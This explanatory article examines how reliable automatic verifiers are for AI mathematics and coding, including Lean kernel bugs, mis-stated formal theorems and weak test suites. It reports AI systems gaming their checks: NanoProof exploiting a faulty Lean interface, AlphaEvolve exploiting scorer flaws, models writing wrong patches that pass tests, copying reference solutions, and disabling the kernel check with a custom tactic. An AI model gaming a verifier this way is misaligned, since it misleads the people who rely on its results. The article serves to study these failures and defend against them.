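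Most systems also set a time limit, which makes Lean reject some correct proofs but cannot make it accept a wrong one. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Fifteen seconds worked best overall, and five seconds worked worst because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. The 30-second limit sometimes did worse than shorter ones, which Kim and Yun attribute to the shorter limits teaching the model to write concise proofs. Learning to be concise may help with competition problems, but it is a handicap when the only known approach takes a long time to check. In tests of *h1* (2026), a more recent prover, every attempt at one Erdős problem ran into Lean's time limits.

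### Why strange proofs are safe

Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether it is elegant or familiar. Kripner and Straka give an example from their training run, a 30-step proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i). Most of the steps rearrange terms to no purpose, and one cites irrelevant facts about sines and cosines. A human marker might well have lost patience with it, but the proof is correct. A clean-up program reduced it to three steps before adding it to the training data.

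Developers can therefore let the generator search freely. A proof that no mathematician would have thought of counts as much as a familiar one. An unfamiliar proof of a correctly stated theorem is a danger only if the checker has a fault.

This protection depends on the kernel checking everything that earns a reward. An early version of the interface between NanoProof and Lean accepted tactics without passing their results to the kernel. The prover found 12 false proofs that the interface accepted. Lean rejected the example that Kripner and Straka print. If such proofs had gone into the training data, the network would have learned to produce more of them. Kripner and Straka now have the kernel check each piece of a proof as the prover adds it, and they run every finished proof through Lean separately. AlphaProof also ended with a separate check of the complete proof, which confirmed that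 it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel also checks only the proof, not what happens on the computer while Lean builds it. Tactics are programs, and Asher and colleagues warn that a Lean file written by an AI agent can run arbitrary code before the kernel checks any proof term. They confine each agent to an isolated part of the operating system and limit what it can access and how much computing power it can use.

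## What does a passed proof check establish?

When Lean accepts a proof, it shows that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and everything it imports. The Lean Language Reference explains the blue double tick beside a finished theorem in roughly these terms. The tick doesn't establish that the checker is free of faults or that the formal statement means what people think it means.

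The axioms are the easiest part to inspect. An author could make anything provable by adding a convenient axiom, or leave a gap with the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, which let people treat two propositions as equal if each implies the other, choose an element from any non-empty type, and merge equivalent objects. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks authors to confirm that a proof uses no other axioms, that the whole project compiles, and that the build includes the file with the main theorem.

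### A false disproof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture is that the 3n + 1 loop described earlier reaches 1 from every starting value. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left part of one unusual kind of definition unchecked. Nanoda did check that part but lacked a different check, which would have caught an expression used in the disproof. A fix for nanoda had come out a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean.

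On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a proposition that no consistent system can prove. Every statement follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" any of them. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug did not affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that might be dishonest. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz bug was more serious because it could be exploited even when comparator was used, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

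A second checker adds protection only to the extent that its faults are independent of the first one's. If two checkers each independently accepted one wrong proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million. But checkers can share faults. Lean4lean, another alternative kernel, had the same bug as the official one because its author had ported that part of the code. A generator can also search for a proof that exploits a different fault in each checker. Kumar thinks the timing of the nanoda report was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen it.

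In response to this episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and they found and fixed several more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference warns that some of that release's soundness bugs would have affected people who relied on comparator without a second checker.

### Is it worth storing the proof?

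Lawrence Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. Paulson works on Isabelle, a proof assistant whose kernel defines a protected data type called a theorem. Other code can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's rules of inference. The existence of a theorem is therefore evidence that it was derived by those rules, so Isabelle doesn't need to keep the steps of the proof.

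Lean builds a complete proof term, which other programs can check later. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. Every proof term takes up memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, described something close to such a case, in which nanoda rejected the faults from the bug hunt. But researchers had searched for those faults deliberately, and nobody had caught a false theorem in ordinary use. De Moura also noted that fooling both checkers had taken two separate bugs, and that anyone who relies on a second checker needs a current version.

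The better argument for proof terms is that they help us check proofs from authors we don't trust. Some people suggested that Lean should restrict programs that can pass definitions directly to the kernel, since the Collatz disproof depended on one. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker could write the compiled files directly or tamper with memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own. If the proof is stored, a checker can verify it on a separate machine without running any of the author's code, whereas systems like Isabelle normally recheck a theorem by rerunning the author's proof script.

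Paulson's other complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in one of those rules. Isabelle derives such types outside its kernel from a few basic principles, and a mistake there can't create a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he recommends related systems with even smaller kernels to people who care most about soundness. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify their kernel's logic, which brings Lean somewhat closer to his position.

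### Kernels with a correctness proof

More checkers make an undetected fault less likely, but they can't rule one out. By October 2026, Lean also came with con-leche, a kernel that has itself been mathematically proved consistent. Claude proved this under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

The proof gives everything in Lean a meaning in set theory. Roughly, each type stands for a set, and a proof of a proposition stands for a member of that proposition's set. The theorem is that, for every possible input, if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, all of them make sense under this reading. False stands for the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

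Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). This approach needed a correctness argument only for the proof being checked, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche doesn't need that bookkeeping, because a single correctness proof covers every run of its algorithm. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

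The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel also checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument slightly circular. A remaining kernel bug could in principle have let a wrong correctness proof through, but only if the proof triggered it.

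The proof also describes con-leche as an algorithm, but a computer runs the compiled version, so a fault in Lean's compiler or in the library that handles large numbers could still produce a wrong verdict. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Both checkers would then accept a wrong proof only if two different compilers failed in the same way. De Moura's more immediate worry is that existing methods of exporting and rechecking proofs won't cope with libraries of a billion lines, which people have begun to propose.

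Breitner writes that the fear of AI agents cheating by exploiting Lean has so far been theoretical. He has seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky, but no agent that tried it without an explicit request. This is the experience of one well-placed developer, and it concerns bugs in Lean itself. NanoProof, without being asked, found 12 false proofs that its interface to Lean accepted.

### When the formal statement is wrong

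A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

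Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. He formalizes it as the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right and compiles, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose someone corrected the problem with zero but accidentally limited n to multiples of 4. The statement would then be true, but it would follow from the n = 4 case, which Fermat himself proved. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it covered the whole theorem.

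Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, the reporter 梦晨 (2026) cites an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five widely used collections of Lean problems. The findings included false statements, theorems with no real content and unreliable axioms.

A Lean expert can read the statement in a moment if it uses only familiar ideas, but needs much longer if Mathlib lacks the definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

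Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the AI company Axiom announced it had proved in Lean. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

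He considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong sporadic group, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof is weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally described every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial but still provable.

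### Code that covers less than the paper

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, with claimed solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported a few days later that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the translations were finished. He had no reason to expect the other results to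 fail his questions, but people had not yet gone through them systematically. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One exception is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but the accepted theorem doesn't cover that.

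### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A dispute in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to settle whether a formal statement is right. Every group has an associated object called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes have the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T). ICC means that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and property (T) is a kind of rigidity. On August 1, OpenAI announced a counterexample, supported by 37,000 lines of Lean.

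The next day, as 梦晨 reports, J. L. Nielsen published a paper arguing that one of OpenAI's groups meets neither condition. He suggested that the code might define property (T) differently from Kazhdan, that a proof about part of the group might have passed for a proof about all of it, or that the group in the code might not be the one in OpenAI's written description. He did not allege a fault in Lean. He admitted that he had not checked every link in the code, and that the code's lemmas for a second group might well prove the ICC condition. Nielsen concludes that the conjecture remains open, according to an abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon.

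Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compile, but that doesn't settle the dispute. If Lean is consistent, and one file proves that a group meets a condition while another proves that it doesn't, the two files must define the group or the condition differently. Someone has to read the definitions to find out which file has them right.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Nielsen directly, but other mathematical work counts against his claim. Zhou (2026), who had been working on the problem independently, gives a different counterexample in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions, and explains that they differ because only one contains elements of order four. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, constructs another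 pair. One group is a textbook example of property (T), and the other inherits the property because it shares a large enough subgroup with the first. Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, now lists the conjecture as disproved. Given the other two counterexamples, the conjecture would be false even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's code.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

Sometimes the formal statement is right but the formal proof differs from the one in the paper. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It proves that a solution can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. Scientific American reported that certification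 in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness", which is a fair description of the theorem but not of the 166-page paper.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of the difference. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A written proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, and so is the claim, since x − 1 is negative when x is 0. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the model's proof even though the written proof was wrong.

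They found similar changes in the Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The written argument sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while the Lean code uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different method.

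A model that translates a written proof into Lean is likely to change the argument, because developers have it revise its code until the checker accepts a proof of the main theorem. Any valid proof of that theorem passes, whether or not it follows the written argument. If the written argument has an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that it contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formal versions of the "results presented in" the paper, which can be read as a claim about the main theorems only. The discrepancy doesn't matter to someone who just wants to know whether the equations can blow up, but anyone who uses the four-derivative lemma in another proof would be relying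 on a claim that Lean has not checked.

They also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because a program would have to resolve every possible ambiguity. As with halting, this result is about handling every possible input, so it is still possible to compare one lemma with its Lean version, though they describe their own comparison as delicate and very time-consuming.

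### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no accompanying paper, so its 17 million lines of Lean were the only version of the proof. The Lean community blog certified it, answering Buzzard's four questions one by one.

Compiling a project this large is difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about it until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof's 175,187 modules compiled without errors for Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, on the day of the release, and dozens of other people soon reported the same.

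The next step was to get the proof away from the code that had produced it. Sutherland exported the proof terms to a file of 61.6 gigabytes, a good illustration of Paulson's spare car. The file contains no instructions that could run, so nothing hidden in the source code could interfere with the checks. Several kernels then went through the proof:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | accepted the full export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
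| nanoda | accepted the full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 modules | finished about five hours after the code had compiled |
| Lean's official kernel | accepted the export by the next day | not given; it uses a single thread |

Lean4lean hit its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time declined to give a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Neither problem indicates an error in the proof, since both came from the checkers' incompleteness.

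Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so the company that produced the proof also made the AI that operated the checkers. Anyone can repeat the checks, because Sutherland published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard's third question was whether the code proved the right statement. Somewhere in its 17 million lines, the term "Riemann hypothesis" might have been given a different definition. The community therefore wrote a short file that contains the statement without a proof and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the library's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official version and that the library used only the three standard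 axioms.

That left people to read the statement itself, including its two exceptions to the rule that every zero has real part 1/2. The first covers any input s of the form −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. These are the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have always set aside. Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If they started at 1, the exception would miss −2, and the statement would be false. The second exception is s = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value. A function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at s = 1, and the exception excludes that point from the statement.

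This definition came from Mathlib and had already been vetted. Alpöge's release also proves a generalised hypothesis about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and three of those statements were its own rather than Mathlib's. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the full text, a little over twenty lines, and removes one clause at a time to see what would change. In two of the statements, a condition requires the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0. Allowing 0 would include zeros that lie on the line where the real part is 0, making the statement false. Lean would then have had no proof to accept, so someone would have noticed the mistake. A condition that was too strict might have gone unnoticed, so someone had to read all twenty lines.

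None of this requires anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to that in *The Industrialization of Noise*, which they wrote about OpenAI's October papers two days before the Riemann proof appeared. They repeat an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem comes to count as true only after mathematicians have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. This is a poor description of how people came to believe the Riemann hypothesis, because the Lean community declared full confidence within a day, before anyone could have read the argument through.

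They have a stronger case about understanding, since a list of accepted steps doesn't give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. People have begun to extract those ideas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the source code. It places the main difficulty in one estimate about sums over prime numbers, from which the rest follows by more familiar methods.

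## What can tests, simulators and scoring programs check?

A proof checker is useful only once someone has written the work as a formal proof. Most automatic verifiers are simpler. They run the candidate solution and measure the result. Unit tests, simulators and scoring programs all work this way. Simulators calculate how a design would behave under a set of equations, and scoring programs turn the outcome of a run into a number.

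Tests, simulators and scoring programs give exact results for each run, so their value depends on how much of the specification the run covers. When the task is to find an object, such as two factors of 8,051, one run can check the whole specification. Running a sorting program on one list shows only that it can sort that list. For an aircraft wing design, even a thorough run shows only how the wing behaves in the simulator.

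### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., *Nature*, 2024), a language model wrote short programs that built mathematical objects, and a scoring program ranked the programs by the objects they built. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch among the first systems to use a language model to get results on open problems. FunSearch found record-sized cap sets, collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It also found better rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

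Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on larger programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any advice from the user.
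3. A language model proposes edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it. Easy tests come first, so that faulty programs drop out before the expensive ones.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, which favours high scores but also keeps a variety of approaches.

The language model doesn't change, so a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to score it. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, and scoring one program can take hours.

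For most of the mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object rather than build it directly. Each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it receives the score of the object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

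### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

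Any method of this type corresponds to a way of writing a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 table as a sum of simple tables, one for each multiplication. The search uses ordinary computer decimals, which make its sums only approximately right, so the scorer rounds every number in the proposed method to the nearest whole or half number. A computer can then add the 48 simple tables exactly and compare all 4,096 entries with the fixed table. A single run that finds a match proves that the method works for every pair of matrices, because the table completely defines the multiplication.

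Georgiev and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team took a day or two, often in fields it didn't know well. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve later found new combinatorial structures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

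Like the weak Schur partitions described earlier, these results show what can be achieved, but not whether something better is possible. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The best proven upper limit is 868.

Running a program also checks less when the goal is a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues studied a problem about small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, and wanted a construction that works for infinitely many prime numbers. The scorer ran each program on many large primes, which left infinitely many untested. In three dimensions, the AI system Deep Think wrote a proof of the general formula, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check Deep Think's proofs by hand.

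### Loopholes in the scoring code

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scorer instead of solving the problem. This happened on the first problem they tried, which asked for a function whose integrals satisfy a certain inequality as tightly as possible. The scorer estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that made these estimates badly wrong and earned an impossibly high score. The team would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals a computer can calculate exactly as finite sums. That restriction worked on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

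In another case, AlphaEvolve searched for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Paul Erdős had asked whether such a polygon exists. Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's coauthors, recounts in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first scorer counted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the scorer counted their distances as equal. The revised scorer divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which penalises crowding. With that scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

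The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the shape's position only at certain moments would miss any part that passes through a wall between those moments. The team anticipated this, so its scorer counted only the area that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the optimal shape, known as Gerver's sofa.

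Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks a guaranteed upper and lower limit for every value. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, a program using ordinary computer decimals can't determine whether a point lies exactly on a line. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but excluded some valid arrangements that can't exist on such a grid. Similarly, the sofa scorer may leave out some usable area to avoid counting area that doesn't fit.

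### Unit tests sample the inputs

Most programs have to work on far more inputs than anyone can try, so test suites cover only a sample of them. A function of two 32-bit numbers, for example, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

If a program fails on a fraction q of its inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in a thousand will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 tests to lower that to 5%. This calculation assumes the program's failures are unrelated to the choice of tests, but someone who knows the tests can write a program that passes all of them and fails on every other input.

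SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The model writes a patch (a set of code changes), and the project's tests check whether it resolves the issue. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that were meant to be wrong but pass, to measure how often the tests accept a wrong patch. Rajan ran the official tests on each patch in the task's own software environment and gave the model two more rounds to learn from its failures. The first version of the paper reports that at least one such patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks (28.5%).

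That figure comes from 49 tasks in only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, though others have since cited it as a property of the whole benchmark, for example in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). Rajan later lowered it to 22.4%, or 11 tasks, because on three of the original 14 the only "wrong" patches that passed turned out to contain the correct fix. The rate falls to 8.2% if a patch counts as wrong only when it fails on an input that the issue describes. The rate also depends on which model is trying to beat the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, beat them on 28 of the 49 tasks (57%) in one run when it could see part of the correct patch, and on about 32% without that help.

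*SWE-Proof* (2026) examines patches that a model wrote as honest attempts at all 500 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the official tests on 85.0% of the tasks. An automated audit searched for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the reference patch. It found no such input for only 58.2% of the tasks. Some of the differences may be harmless, because a bug can have more than one valid fix.

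*Arctic-SWE* (2026) found that nearly a third of its runnable training tasks gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. Its explanation is that the person who writes the tests usually has the fix already and wants to make sure the old bug doesn't return. Such tests don't have to rule out every wrong fix a model might try. The same suite can also reject correct patches, because the issue often leaves out details that the tests require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found this on 1,091 of the 2,265 tasks it audited in another collection, SWE-Gym. To confirm each case, AI agents wrote an alternative patch that followed the task description, and the tests rejected it.

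Models don't necessarily exploit a weak test suite. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on the benchmark DeepSWE 1.1 and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. That is a lower bound, because an error counted only if three separate model reviews agreed on it. Rajan also cites another audit, with different models and a different standard, that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The gap suggests that nobody has a reliable estimate yet. Weak tests are a greater problem in training, where a model can learn to write wrong patches that pass.

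### Simulators and the world

A simulator can be wrong because it solves its equations inaccurately or because the equations leave out something that matters in the world.

Evolutionary searches exposed inaccuracies of the first sort long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many cases, including Karl Sims's attempt to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which advances motion in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

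A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. If it oscillates at ω radians per second and each step lasts h seconds, the Euler method multiplies its energy by exactly 1 + ω²h² at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds and ω = 1, the energy grows by about 1% in a simulated second, which is easy to overlook. With ω = 50, it grows by 25% per step, or about five billion times in a second. An engineer who tested only slow movements would think the simulator was accurate, but a search that rewards speed could easily find the fast movements that gain energy.

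In another experiment from the same collection, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their bodies sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed them back out let them vibrate across the floor. After Sims fixed the bugs in his own simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

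More accurate arithmetic doesn't help when a simulator's equations are incomplete. In the protein-design experiment described earlier, the verifier and the more demanding check were both models that predict a protein's structure, so a design could pass both and still not fold into the predicted structure in a test tube. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks needing manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

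### Making the checks harder to fool

One remedy for weak tests is to keep some of them hidden. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built a deliberately flawed checker for small programming tasks and tried it on 100 wrong programs. It accepted 55, including some that merely printed the expected answer. Requiring the function to return the answer cut the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. This result covers only those 100 programs, and Ray warns that a stricter checker can reject correct ones.

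Hidden tests are of little use if the model can find the answers elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those still passed. The new version cuts off network access while the model works and removes the project's history, where the fix might appear. It also undoes any changes the model made to the tests, then runs its own copy of the tests, whereas the old version only told models not to edit them.

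Rajan attacked this improved benchmark too and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two dangerous arguments in the tests. A formal proof about the program could cover every input, given a precise specification.

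The usual remedy is to add more tests, but these need checking too. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests failed on the correct patch. A second model read the tests and judged that they had repaired 7 of 8 weak tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair. Rajan now requires every new test to pass on the correct patch and fail on the wrong one, and found such a test for each of the 23 weak tasks.

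Scientific tasks need a different check because their graders usually accept any answer within some tolerance. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 such tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the graders on them. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it gave full marks when every location in the table was missing. An AI agent told to fool these graders had failed on all 61 tasks it finished, so a grader can be unsound even if one attacker fails to fool it.

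The scorer should also run where the candidate can't interfere with it. In one task from the Terminal-Bench 4.1 benchmark, an attack got a false Lean proof accepted with a custom tactic that turned off the kernel's type check. Rechecking the exported proof in a separate process, as Sutherland did for the Riemann hypothesis, prevents this.

For claims about the physical world, someone eventually has to run the experiment. One of AlphaEvolve's newest results has been tested this way. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve proposed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, which made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on Willow, the company's quantum processor. Noise that the design calculations left out would have affected those runs.

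Experiments also need reliable measurements. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, tried to make inorganic compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and its team reported dozens of successes in 2023. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point out that later scrutiny focused on how the laboratory had identified its products. The claim of success depended on software that interpreted X-ray patterns to identify what the robots had made.

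## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed verifier?

The damage from using a flawed verifier as a filter is easy to calculate. When a model is trained against one, the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce the errors the verifier accepts.

### Filtering with a flawed verifier

Suppose a share p of a model's candidates is right, and the verifier accepts right candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Of all the candidates, a share pt is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore:

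pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, 98% of the answers it accepts are right when half of the candidates are right. That figure drops to about 34% when one candidate in 100 is right, and to about 5% when one in 1,000 is. A flaw that hardly matters on easy problems can therefore leave most accepted answers wrong on hard ones. For 95% of accepted answers to be right when one candidate in 1,000 is right, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 19,000. If it accepts no wrong answers, every accepted answer is right, however rare right answers are.

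Searching longer doesn't improve this share. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that false positives limit what a program can gain by resampling until something passes, however much computing power it has. If the model can't solve the problem at all, p is zero and every accepted answer is wrong.

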